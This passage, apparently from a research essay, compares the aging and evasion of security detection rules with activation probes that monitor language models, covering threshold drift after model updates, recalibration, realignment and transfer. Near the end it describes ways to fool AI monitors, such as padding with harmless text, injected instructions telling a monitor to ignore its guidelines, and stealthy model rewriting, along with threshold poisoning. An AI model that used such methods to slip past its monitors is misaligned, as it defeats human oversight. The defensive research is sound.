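| Program that starts PowerShell | any of five background programs, including `svchost` | the same five, but `svchost` doesn't count if it is running scheduled tasks or one common group of Windows services |
| How PowerShell starts | directly or through the command prompt | the same |
| Exceptions | none | anything in the folder of SCCM |

The maintainers didn't change the rule's logic for ten quarters. In 2024 they added the exception for SCCM, Microsoft's tool for installing and managing software across an organisation, because it kept triggering the rule. They revised the rule several times over the next seven quarters. Some of the edits only rewrote long chains of ORs as equivalent compact lists, but adding the conditions on `svchost` changed what the rule matched. The rule now raises fewer alerts, but it probably misses some real lateral movement,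 because attackers can also start programs on another computer by scheduling a task there.

SCCM is much older than the rule, so organisations that used it probably got false alarms from the start. The harmless environment may not have changed by 2024; someone may only have reported the false alarms by then. A shared rule runs in a new environment whenever another organisation installs it. Activation rules will have the same problem, since a rule that raises few false alarms on a bank's customer-service chatbot may raise many on a chatbot for novelists.

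The exception may itself go out of date. If an organisation stops using SCCM, the rule will still ignore everything in that folder, including anything an attacker puts there. Maintainers rarely remove exceptions. They add an exception to solve an immediate problem, and removing it later requires finding out why it was there. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined the same 8,234 changes to Sigma rules that Long and Evans had analysed, and found that maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years.

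### Old rules that still catch attacks

Age alone is a poor reason to discard a rule. At the SOC that Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues studied, 10 of the 42 incidents were caught only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One of these rules had gone over nine years without an update. Many SOCs switch off old rules, and if this one had done so, it would have missed nearly a quarter of its incidents. (Another four depended entirely on rules no more than a week old.)

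One of the old rules, last updated in 2014, targeted Zeus, a family of malware that finds its controller by generating many domain names and trying them one after another. Most of these domains don't exist, so an infected computer gets many "no such domain" replies. The rule raises an alert only after several such replies for names with the structure typical of Zeus. It caused hardly any work for the analysts. When it contributed to detecting an incident, the infection was different malware that generated domain names in a similar way.

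A list of the exact domains that Zeus used in 2014 would have been useless by then. The rule lasted because its writer had described how the names were built, and later malware built its names similarly. This is encouraging for GAVEL, whose cognitive elements are at least as general. People were extorting money with threats long before Zeus, and they will very likely continue to.

But rules that describe threats in general terms can raise more unneeded alerts. Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues derived six principles of rule design from 54 noisy rules and discussions with two experts, then tested them on 182 rules in six groups. One principle was to match something that similar threats have in common. In three of the groups, rules that did this raised significantly more unneeded alerts, between 0.8 and 1.9 more per rule per day. A related principle, allowing the pattern to appear in different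 positions, had no significant effect on the number of alerts. It protects against attackers who merely rearrange a web request, so it looks like a way to make a rule last longer without many extra alerts.

Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues also warn against rules that match only a proxy for an attack. One of their examples is a rule that looks for the label that programs written in the language Go send by default when they contact a website. Some malware sends this label, but so does some ordinary software, and each new harmless Go program can add to the false alarms. A rule that relies on a proxy can become less accurate over time because malware stops using the proxy or because harmless programs start using it.

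But this SOC relied mostly on specific rules rather than general ones. Rules that look for domain names in network requests contributed to 32 of the 42 incidents, and most of these rules name specific domains. They contributed so often partly because the sensors at the larger customer mostly saw requests for domain names, which left other rules with less to match. Rules that name specific domains go out of date fastest, so they are only useful if someone keeps replacing them.

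### Collections that mostly grow

Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied how that replacement works in practice. They had access to a security company that monitored hundreds of networks with four rulesets, three commercial and one its own, containing about 130,000 rules in total. Records of the company's own rules go back to 2008, but those of the commercial rules cover only the two or three years before 2021.

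All four rulesets grew. The company's own went from 20 rules to 2,065. One commercial ruleset, from Cisco's Talos group, grew from 9,908 rules to 12,760, as Talos steadily added rules and deleted almost none. The two from Emerging Threats also grew, apart from occasional purges that removed thousands of rules at once, many of which named servers that criminals had since abandoned.

Only about 23% of all rules, and 3% of Talos rules, had any change to what they detected while in use. Many of the other updates altered only metadata, such as a rule's description, and some changes to the detection part were technical. In one case, Emerging Threats made the same change to how nearly 4,000 rules read requests for domain names, but the rules still searched for the same domains as before. Judging a ruleset by the date of its last update can therefore easily be misleading.

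The 23% is far below the 56% that Long and Evans found for log rules. Part of the gap must come from the shorter records of the commercial rulesets, which left less time for edits. Log rules may also need more upkeep because they depend on field names that differ between products and versions, while the basic format of internet traffic rarely changes. If so, activation rules that point to a feature number or a position in a model's activations would need at least as much upkeep as log rules.

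The company's own rules led to the most incidents per week when they were new, and the number levelled off within several weeks. A typical old rule catches less than a new one, but a ruleset contains many old rules, and a few of them still matter, as the ten incidents that only old rules caught show.

### Neglected or sound?

If nobody edits a rule, its maintainers may have neglected it, or it may work and need no fixes.

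There is good evidence that rules are neglected. Most get no feedback of any kind. In Vermeer and colleagues' study, 85% never raised an alert. Among the company's own rules, those that had caused at least one false alarm serious enough to investigate had their detection logic changed 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.25 times for rules that had never fired. So maintainers edit the rules that cause them trouble, and they rarely hear about missed attacks. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or manage network rules, and only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One said he easily found domains and addresses three or four years old in a ruleset his organisation paid for.

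Rules also don't start out good enough to be left alone. In *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026), 60 participants, mostly students, and a few experienced analysts wrote rules for recorded attacks. They could test their drafts on only some of the recordings. The participants had trouble writing rules that also worked on the hidden recordings, and experience made surprisingly little difference. A rule that nobody revises keeps the gaps in its first draft. Even long-established rules can be improved a lot. When an analyst rewrote some of the SOC's noisier rules for *Ruling the Unruly*, the new versions raised 98% fewer alerts over 27 days, and in a separate test they still detected the successful attacks.

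The case for soundness rests partly on the ten incidents and partly on how little old attacks may change. A rule for a flaw in a 2015 version of a program doesn't need updating if the attack on that version still looks the same. If nobody runs the program any more, the rule is useless but does little harm. One of the company's rule writers in *Ruling the Rules* gave a reason to keep old rules: "you cannot say for certain that an actor wouldn't use the old version".

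Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023), in *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity...*, come closest to directly testing whether updates repair inadequate rules. They ran about 70 versions each of the Snort and Suricata rulesets, dating from 2017 to 2020, on the same two recordings of network traffic, from July 2017 and February 2018. The attacks in both recordings were labelled. If updates do repair such rules, the later versions should have caught more attacks.

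On the 2017 recording, Suricata's true-positive rate rose by less than 1% with each year's ruleset. Snort's fell by more than 5% between the 2017 and 2018 rulesets, fell slightly further in 2019, and then rose by more than 19% in 2020. Much of that rise came from a single new rule about connections with a missing opening exchange, which fired thousands of times and also flagged harmless traffic. For each recording, Asad and colleagues traced the changes in Snort's performance to just five rules. Rules that list suspicious addresses were much less stable. A large group of Suricata's address rules fired on the 2018 recording when the ruleset was also from 2018, but hardly at all when it came from another year.

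This suggests that most old rules work about as well as new ones against attacks that stay the same, while lists of addresses expire quickly. But two recordings with a few types of attack are a small sample, and both are older than most of the rulesets. Measuring how rules become less effective with age would require running old rules on newer attacks, such as the rules of 2017 on the attacks of 2020.

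Without such a test, it makes sense to judge unedited rules by what they describe. A rule that names a server or an address and hasn't changed in three years is probably obsolete. One that describes a technique, or an attack on a particular version of a program, may well still work. Nobody knows whether the majority that have never fired still work, and the edit histories don't show this because they record what maintainers did, not what the rules missed. Long and Evans would like these histories linked to false-alarm rates and analysts' verdicts from real SOCs. That would settle the question for rules that fire, but for silent ones, someone would have to stage the attack and see whether the rule still catches it.

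## How activation detectors age when the model changes

The rule for Zeus still caught infections years after its last edit, partly because DNS requests change little from year to year. But a probe's input changes with each new version of a model, which produces different activations for the same text.

### What an update does to a score

A simple probe for threats might have weights of 2 and 1, an added constant of −1, and a detection threshold of 1. If a threatening message produces the activations (1.0, 0.5), its score is 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe detects it. If a model update changes the activations for that message to (0.6, 0.5), the score drops to 0.7 and the probe misses the threat.

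An update that changed them to (1.2, 0.1) would move the activations slightly further but leave the score at 1.5, because the two changes cancel out. Whether the activations move along the probe's direction therefore matters more than how far they move.

A model update can make a detector less accurate in two ways. It may change the order of the scores, so that harmful texts no longer rank above harmless ones and the AUROC falls. Or it may shift all the scores up or down together, which preserves the ranking but leaves the threshold in the wrong place. Most research has measured the ranking, although the threshold seems to be the more common problem.

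### Does the ranking survive?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest test of the ranking. It covers two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four kinds of probe. One detects harmful requests, one detects high-stakes situations, and one detects personal information. The fourth, called the "refusal" probe, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming, such as a question about killing a Python process.

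Duan trained the probes, froze them, and tested them again after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run. The other seven were fine-tuning (further training on new examples) with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. There were 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, probe, update, layer and training run.

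| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the model's own weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
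| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantized model) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is too large to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the number of cells suggests. Merging a LoRA adapter into the model hardly changes what the model computes, so the fifth row mostly repeats the fourth. Each probe also appears in five versions trained on overlapping samples of the same data.

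Personal-information probes lost 0.05 or more in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful-request probes, 21% for high-stakes probes and 8% for refusal probes. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, which a model may represent in directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information. And the personal-information probes started out weakest, with a median AUROC of 0.85, so a smaller loss would make them useless.

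If narrow properties age faster, the elements in GAVEL's vocabulary will go stale at different rates, and a rule that joins several with AND will be limited by the worst of them. GAVEL also reads activations while the model writes its reply, and in a small check of 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the reply lost 0.08 AUROC, compared with 0.03 for probes on the prompt.

After an update, the model usually still represented the property, but the old probe was reading the wrong direction. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

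Other studies found much smaller losses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which have only learned to predict text. It then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set, although both kinds of successor had gone through far more training than a small LoRA adapter involves.

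The direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe that points 35 degrees away from the right direction still measures cos 35°, or 82%, of the gap between the two groups, which is usually enough to separate them. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the gap.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also found almost no change in ranking. They consider the difference from Duan's results still unexplained. One possible explanation is the choice of layer. Duan pooled six fixed layers, while Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, used whichever layer worked best before the update, as a sensible operator would. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.11. Duan's probes also read only the last token of the prompt, while the others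 averaged over several tokens, which may be steadier.

The ranking of the four probes by stability isn't settled either. Bakker and Louizos ran a smaller experiment on the same collection of alarming-sounding prompts that Duan used for the refusal probe, the most stable of the four. Their standard probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC after fine-tuning on refusals. It would be unwise to exempt any type of probe from testing just because it did well in one study.

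### The threshold moves even when the ranking doesn't

Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version and kept the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 such updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 cases was stale by Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in another.

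The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, because it was flagging far more prompts of every kind. With 100,000 harmless prompts a day, daily false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to about 15,000.

Between the first two versions of Mistral's chat model, by contrast, false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their former rate, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. Analysts would notice a surge in false alarms within hours, but they might welcome a drop in alerts as a sign of fewer attacks.

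A model update can raise a detector's false alarm rate without changing its AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, AUROC stays the same, but the threshold now flags every harmless prompt whose old score was above 1.326. That is 9.2% of them, about nine times as many as before.

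For the harmful prompts, assume a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation:

| | Before the update | Every score rises by 1 | Every score falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.0% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

AUROC depends only on which prompt in each pair scores higher, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it. The last column happens to be very close to what Shire and Kim measured between the two versions of Mistral's chat model.

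False-positive rates grow by a larger factor when the threshold is strict. The same shift of 1 raises a 5% rate to 26%, about five times as high, and a 0.1% rate to 1.8%, 18 times as high. In Shire and Kim's data, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases with a 1% threshold but in only five with a 5% threshold. This increase most affects operators who process a lot of harmless text, because they need strict thresholds.

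A change in spread has a similar effect. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows to 1.5, the threshold of 2.326 flags 6% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim checked whether the mean and standard deviation were enough to account for the new false-positive rates. Estimates based on these two values were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 57 of 63 cells. Most of those cells had barely moved, though, and among the 22 that had, the estimates were that close in 17.

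How much an operator should worry depends on the kind of update. Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine cases, which mostly turned a base model into a chat model. The other nine cases were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, and the threshold failed in three of them. These cases are closer to what most operators will face. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of update.

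Small updates aren't necessarily safe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves, on either general instructions or safety data. After just 25 training steps on one safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. Training for longer did not make it worse. A developer who patches a model to make it safer may therefore upset its safety probes more than one who teaches it to write better emails. (This rests on one training run per dataset.)

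Drift compounds in rules that combine elements. Suppose a rule needs two elements, and each detector wrongly fires on 1% of harmless conversations. If the errors are independent, the rule wrongly fires on 0.01%. After the shift in the example, each detector wrongly fires on 9.2% and the rule on 0.85%, 85 times as often. If the shift goes the other way and each detector's catch rate falls from 75% to 37%, the rule's catch rate falls from 56% to 14%. Real errors are not independent, so these numbers are rough, but GAVEL's use of AND probably makes it more sensitive to model updates than a single probe.

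### Testing and re-setting the threshold

Outdated activation detectors are easier to manage than most outdated security rules in one respect. Whoever runs a model knows when they replace it and can test every detector that day, whereas attackers change their tools without notice.

Shire and Kim's test needs no new labels. The operator runs the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold through the updated model and computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores. A normal curve with those values gives an estimate of the new false-positive rate. The test raises a warning if this estimate is at least double or at most half what the same calculation gave before the update. In the example above, a new mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 would put 6.4% of harmless prompts over the threshold instead of 1%, which would trigger the warning.

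Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the normal-curve test caught 92% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved and correctly passed 90% of the rest. A test based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%. An even simpler method, counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold, did about as well as the normal-curve test (94% and 89%). A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught 97%, but also flagged nearly half of the updates that had done no damage.

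If the threshold has moved, the operator can set a new one from the same prompts by placing it where 1% of their new scores lie above it. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this repair, the false-positive rate returned to within a few percent of its target on average. Whoever stores the prompts also has to protect them, because an attacker who slips in even a few harmful prompts can push the new threshold so high that the probe misses most attacks.

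Makers of security software already recalibrate in this way. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco for attack detectors that companies retrain often. Every retraining changes the scores, which breaks any system with a fixed threshold. The method therefore converts the scores at each release, using only harmless examples, so that a score of 0.5 always corresponds to one false alarm per 1,000 harmless cases.

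Berlin also gives a rule for how many harmless examples this takes. For a target false-positive rate *p* and a relative error *r*, the number is roughly

`n = 4 / (r² × p)`

To get within 25% of a 1% target (0.75% to 1.25%), an operator needs 4 / (0.25² × 0.01) = 6,400 examples. A 0.1% target requires 64,000. Shire and Kim re-set their thresholds with 1,000 prompts, which by this formula gives a relative error of 63% for a 1% target, so a single re-set could land between about 0.4% and 1.6%. Their results look more exact because they averaged over many random splits of the prompts.

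The examples also have to resemble the traffic the probe will monitor. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* reports that a transferred probe, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts, raised false alarms on 31% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. A probe trained directly on the new model had 27%, so moving the probe between models wasn't the main cause. Setting the threshold on alarming-sounding harmless prompts brought false alarms down to about 5%, and the transferred probe still caught 81% of the unsafe prompts. So thresholds don't transfer as well as rankings do, and a shared library can't supply one threshold that suits every operator.

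Re-setting the threshold also can't change how a probe ranks prompts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports on a probe after fine-tuning with a small number of examples. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts passed) was 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. A new threshold, set on 100 harmless prompts, raised it to 0.71, but in the worst case the probe still scored about 0.60 with the new threshold.

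An operator who tests only harmless prompts won't see this kind of damage. After the re-set on the Mistral chat model, Shire and Kim's probe had the right false-positive rate but caught only 35% of harmful prompts, slightly less than the 40% it had caught on the base model. Measuring that catch rate requires labelled harmful prompts, which a shared library could supply.

### Realigning the activations

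When an update has damaged the ranking, the operator can either train a new probe or convert the new activations into the old format. Duan tested the second option, which he calls realignment. It works like this:

1. Run a set of unlabelled texts through the old and new versions of the model and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a mathematical map that turns each text's new activations into something close to its old ones.
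3. From then on, pass all new activations through the map before the old probe reads them.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe had not lost enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a generous threshold, but the actual results were better than that. Probes for personal information had lost about 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to randomly mismatched texts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the same texts in both versions.

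However, Duan judged realignment by how well the probe ranked examples. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map on their own model updates and measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold. With ridge regression, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map that allows only rotations, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. Realignment can restore a probe's ranking and still leave its threshold wrong, so the threshold needs recalibrating too.

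Step 1 requires the old model's activations, so an operator who deletes the old version without saving them can't realign. A model's owner can easily avoid this, but a library that distributes probe weights to strangers would have to distribute the reference texts and their old activations too.

### Moving a probe to a different model

Replacing a model with one from another developer makes the problem worse. Without conversion, a probe for the old model is useless on the new one, even if it can run there. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer, so a probe for one will run on the other. When Bakker and Louizos tried this with unconverted probes on trivia questions, the results were no better than chance.

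The anchor method, which describes each text by its angles to a set of reference texts, does much better. The main version joins the activations of all layers before computing the angles, so layers don't have to be matched between models. The figure of at least 85% of above-chance AUROC is an average for each kind of task, and it is lowest for safety monitoring. On one safety dataset, a probe trained on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.95, and a transferred probe had 0.86. On another, the figures were 0.88 and 0.84.

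Some transfers fail outright. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, transferred safety probes scored only 0.58 and 0.67. A transferred probe for whether the model would solve a maths problem correctly scored 0.52, close to chance, although one trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.79. The model represented the property, but in a form that the transferred probe could not detect. The operator cannot tell from the transfer procedure in advance that a probe will fail in this way.

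AUROC also overstates how well the transferred probes would work in use. In a related safety test, AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.84 after transfer, while the share of cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 61%.

Anchors seem to work best for updates to the same model. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned, anchor-based probes lost at most 0.012 AUROC, while standard probes lost 0.05 to 0.08. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, anchor-based probes lost 0.03 to 0.04 and standard probes lost 0.08 to 0.10. Keeping the anchors' old activations was generally safer than recomputing them with the updated model, which didn't reliably help and sometimes made the all-layer version perform worse.

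*Train Once, Transfer Where?* uses 600 ordinary unlabelled sentences to compute a rotation from one model's activations to another's. On tasks that depend only on the prompt, such as recognising unsafe requests, a probe transferred this way typically kept 94% or more of its above-chance AUROC. More flexible maps, including neural networks, reproduced the activations of ordinary sentences more closely than the rotation did, but the probes worked less well with them. Their median AUROC over four tasks was 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. The ranking was the same when the maps were fitted on 20,000 sentences instead of 600.

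A map can fit the activations better overall and still be less useful to a detector. Suppose ordinary sentences vary a lot in topic, with a variance of 100, but little in how threatening they are, with a variance of 1. A map that reproduces topic exactly and drops threat entirely captures 100 of the 101 units of variance, or about 99%, but a threat probe that relies on it will find nothing. A rotation can't cause this problem because it preserves lengths, so it can't shrink one direction to fit another better.

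Real maps were less extreme but showed the same pattern. Ridge regression shrank the directions in which ordinary sentences vary least about seven times as much as the ones in which they vary most. Probes often need the low-variance directions. These accounted for about 40% of what a probe for maths problem difficulty read. A library that chose its conversion method by how well each method matched ordinary text would therefore choose the wrong one, so it should test the transferred probes instead.

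Training can also fit a probe too closely to the original model. The simplest probe is the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. A more finely tuned probe can do better on the original model by using its small peculiarities, but those don't carry over to another model. For unsafe requests, the simple probe reached 0.97 after transfer and the tuned one 0.91.

In the researchers' own comparison, which covered only probes that read the prompt, the rotation also beat Bakker and Louizos's anchors by 0.11 to 0.19 of AUROC, depending on the type of probe. Results were worse for probes that predict what the model does. When the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer to please the user, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 with the simple probe and from 0.82 to 0.62 with the tuned one. Part of the reason is that different models give in to different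 users, so the correct prediction for one model can be wrong for another. GAVEL's elements mostly describe what a model does, so this result is more relevant to GAVEL than the results on prompts.

The strongest argument against sharing probe weights is that a new probe needs few labelled examples to do equally well. A probe trained directly on the new model matched the transferred one with about 4 labelled examples for unsafe requests, about 20 for two other tasks, and 57 for maths problems. The researchers recommend retraining if the original texts are available, and would use transfer only when those texts have been deleted or can't be shared.

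### What each kind of library has to redo

All three forms of sharing need recalibration at every model release. They differ in what has to happen before it.

| What people share | After an update to the same model | For a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Texts and rules | Recompile, then recalibrate | The same |
| Probe weights | Realign if the ranking has dropped, then recalibrate | Convert with a rotation or anchors, then recalibrate |
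| Feature identifiers | Check that the dictionary still works, then recalibrate | Find or train another dictionary and look up new features |

Recompiling is the most work for a model's owner but also the most dependable option, since retrained probes recovered nearly all the lost performance in Duan's tests. Nobody has measured how GAVEL's detector ages between releases. After a small update, resetting the detector's thresholds might be enough, and the owner could check this with the stored texts.

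Probe weights are easier to maintain as long as the model stays in the same family. Many updates will preserve the way a probe ranks texts, so only its threshold will need resetting. When an update changes the ranking, realigning the new activations with the old ones is a good repair, provided someone kept the old ones. Moving to a different family requires converting the weights, and because this sometimes fails without warning, a few dozen labelled texts would be more useful than the weights.

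Feature identifiers have the least evidence behind them. In earlier research that Tsatsos reviews, a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as the chat version's own dictionary, but one for a small Gemma model transferred poorly. Another study found that old features stayed relevant after chat training but activated in different patterns. So a rule such as "alert if feature 12,345 exceeds 4" may keep its meaning after an update, but the threshold of 4 needs checking. If the developer trains a new dictionary, someone has to rewrite every such rule by hand.

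A library should therefore include labelled test texts, both harmful and harmless, whatever else it shares. Operators would still need their own harmless traffic to set the thresholds, but they could use the test texts to find out on the day of an update which rules had stopped working.

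## Variants and evasion

Model updates shift a probe's scores by accident, but attackers have been getting past signatures since the early days of antivirus software by deliberately changing their programs and messages.

### Same attack, different bytes

Polymorphic viruses, which appeared in 1990, changed most of their bytes with every infection but kept doing the same thing. Each copy encrypted most of the virus under a new key, so only a short decryption routine stayed the same. Antivirus companies wrote signatures for the routine, and virus writers began to vary that too. A routine with ten steps, each of which can be written in five equivalent ways, has 5^10 versions, or nearly 10 million.

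Metamorphic viruses rewrote the whole program for each copy instead of encrypting it. They therefore had no fixed code at any point, whereas a polymorphic virus always decrypts to the same code. Evasion also stopped requiring much skill after a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine in the early 1990s, a module that other people could attach to their own viruses to make them polymorphic.

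On networks, attackers could leave the attack unchanged and mislead the sensor, the intrusion detection system that monitors traffic. Data crosses a network in small packets, which the receiving computer puts back together. The sensor reads copies of the packets and has to predict how the receiving computer will interpret them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that the sensor and the target can end up with different data. In insertion, as they called it, the sensor accepts a packet that the target rejects. For example, a rule that looks for the word "steal" can fail to match because the sensor reads "stxeal", while the target receives "steal". In evasion, the sensor rejects a packet that the target accepts, so it misses part of the attack.

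Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial systems, and all four were vulnerable to evasion. Better signatures wouldn't have helped, because the traffic alone doesn't contain enough information to tell how a particular computer will handle it. Snort and Suricata later added settings for the operating system that each protected computer runs, so that the sensor can reassemble packets the same way that computer does. This makes evasion harder as long as someone keeps the settings up to date.

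### How many Sigma rules can attackers evade?

Log rules seem to be in a better position, because the computer itself records what it did. Hackländer-Jansen, Herzog and Uetz (2024), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, tested this on the 292 Sigma rules that read Windows events for the start of a new program, which made up 41% of all Sigma rules at the time. For each rule, they carried out the malicious action on a Windows 10 computer, checked that the rule fired, and then looked for another way to type the command that did exactly the same thing without triggering the rule.

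| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evadable | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evadable (at least one of the rule's alternatives, but not all) | 19 | 7% |
| Unclear, because the software was unavailable or the analysis would have taken too long | 51 | 17% |
| No evasion found | 112 | 38% |

At least 44% of the rules, and possibly as many as 62%, could be evaded to some degree. The evasions used simple changes, such as adding characters that Windows ignores or reordering the parts of a command.

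Many of these rules are meant to detect a technique, such as making malware start automatically with Windows, but they match the text of a command. The technique stayed the same in every successful evasion. A rule's title can describe something hard for an attacker to change while its condition depends on something easy to change. The same could be true of a rule titled "threatens someone" that runs on a classifier's output.

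### What defenders did about it

A generic signature covers a whole family of malware with one pattern. The pattern leaves gaps where the bytes vary, or matches only the parts that all known versions share. This works while the versions have enough in common, but looser patterns match more harmless files, a problem that general network rules also had.

Emulation lets a scanner detect encrypted viruses. The scanner runs a suspicious program in a simulated computer, waits for it to decrypt itself, and looks for an ordinary signature in the result. One signature can then cover all 10 million versions of the decryption routine. But emulation takes time, so the scanner must eventually stop, and a program that waits long enough may look harmless. Emulation helps less against metamorphic viruses, because they have no fixed code to uncover.

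A signature can also be written for the vulnerability rather than for an exploit, the specific data that takes advantage of it. Suppose a server has a flaw that lets attackers take control by sending a user name longer than 64 characters. A signature for one exploit matches the bytes in that exploit's long name, while a signature for the vulnerability matches any user name over 64 characters, including those in exploits nobody has written yet. The vulnerability signature should also raise few false alarms, since hardly anyone has a user name that long. However, someone has to know about the flaw first, and the sensor has to find the user name in the traffic just as the server would, which is the problem Ptacek and Newsham described.

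Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues added a learned detector, AMIDES, to the existing rules. It compares each new event with the Sigma rules and with past harmless events from the same organisation, and raises an alert if the event looks more like the rules. They used about 155 million harmless events, collected over four weeks from a network with more than 50,000 users, and trained AMIDES on the first two weeks and tested it on the other two. It caught 70% of the evasions and raised no false alerts. For 95% of the evasions it caught, AMIDES included the evaded rule in its top ten suggestions, which gives analysts a starting point for investigation.

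Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues explain that this was possible because Windows records these events deep inside the operating system, where most disguises have already been undone so that the command can run. The recorded event is therefore usually close to the original attack. But the evasions in the test were designed to get past the Sigma rules, not AMIDES.

### Where activation rules rank

In 2013, security analyst David Bianco published the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks the things a defender can look for by how hard they are for attackers to change. The last column below adds a rough counterpart for people who misuse a language model.

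| What the defender looks for | How hard it is for the attacker to change | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A hash, which is a fingerprint of one exact file | Trivial | The exact text of one prompt |
| An internet address or domain name | Easy | A user account |
| Traces that a tool leaves in traffic or on a computer | Annoying | A typical phrase in a prompt |
| The tool itself | Challenging | A reusable jailbreak |
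| The attacker's methods | Tough | What the model does, such as threatening someone about taxes |

The OpenVAS string is a trace of a tool, so it belongs in the middle of the table. The old Zeus rule caught other malware because it described how the domain names were built. It is nearer the bottom, where changes are hardest for attackers to make.

GAVEL's rules seem to belong there too, because a scammer who rewords a threat is still using the same method. One who gives up threats needs another way to frighten people into paying.

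Activation rules also avoid much of the problem that Ptacek and Newsham found. A network sensor interprets packets separately from the machine it protects, so an attacker can exploit differences between the two interpretations. A second model that checks a language model's conversations has the same weakness. A probe reads the activations of the model that is writing the text, so there is no second interpretation to exploit. AMIDES similarly examines a command after Windows has interpreted it.

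### Disguised conversations

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested this argument by disguising their harmful dialogues in three ways: adding a lot of harmless, unrelated text, inserting instructions telling any monitor to ignore its guidelines, and having a language model rewrite the conversations after being told that it was monitored and should avoid detection. For comparison, they had GPT-4 judge the text of the same dialogues, with the definitions behind GAVEL's rules in its prompt. The table shows the share of harmful dialogues caught, averaged over the nine misuse categories, with the worst category in brackets.

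| Disguise | GAVEL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% (86%) | 94% (85%) |
| Harmless padding | 94% (86%) | 23% (0%) |
| Instructions to the monitor | 94% (86%) | 56% (12%) |
| Stealthy rewriting | 95% (71%) | 84% (56%) |

Padding with harmless text hardly affected GAVEL, but GPT-4's catch rate fell to 12% on delusional conversations, 15% on elections and 0% on tax scams. Padding can be a realistic disguise, because a scammer can use a program to strip out the harmless text before sending the message to a victim.

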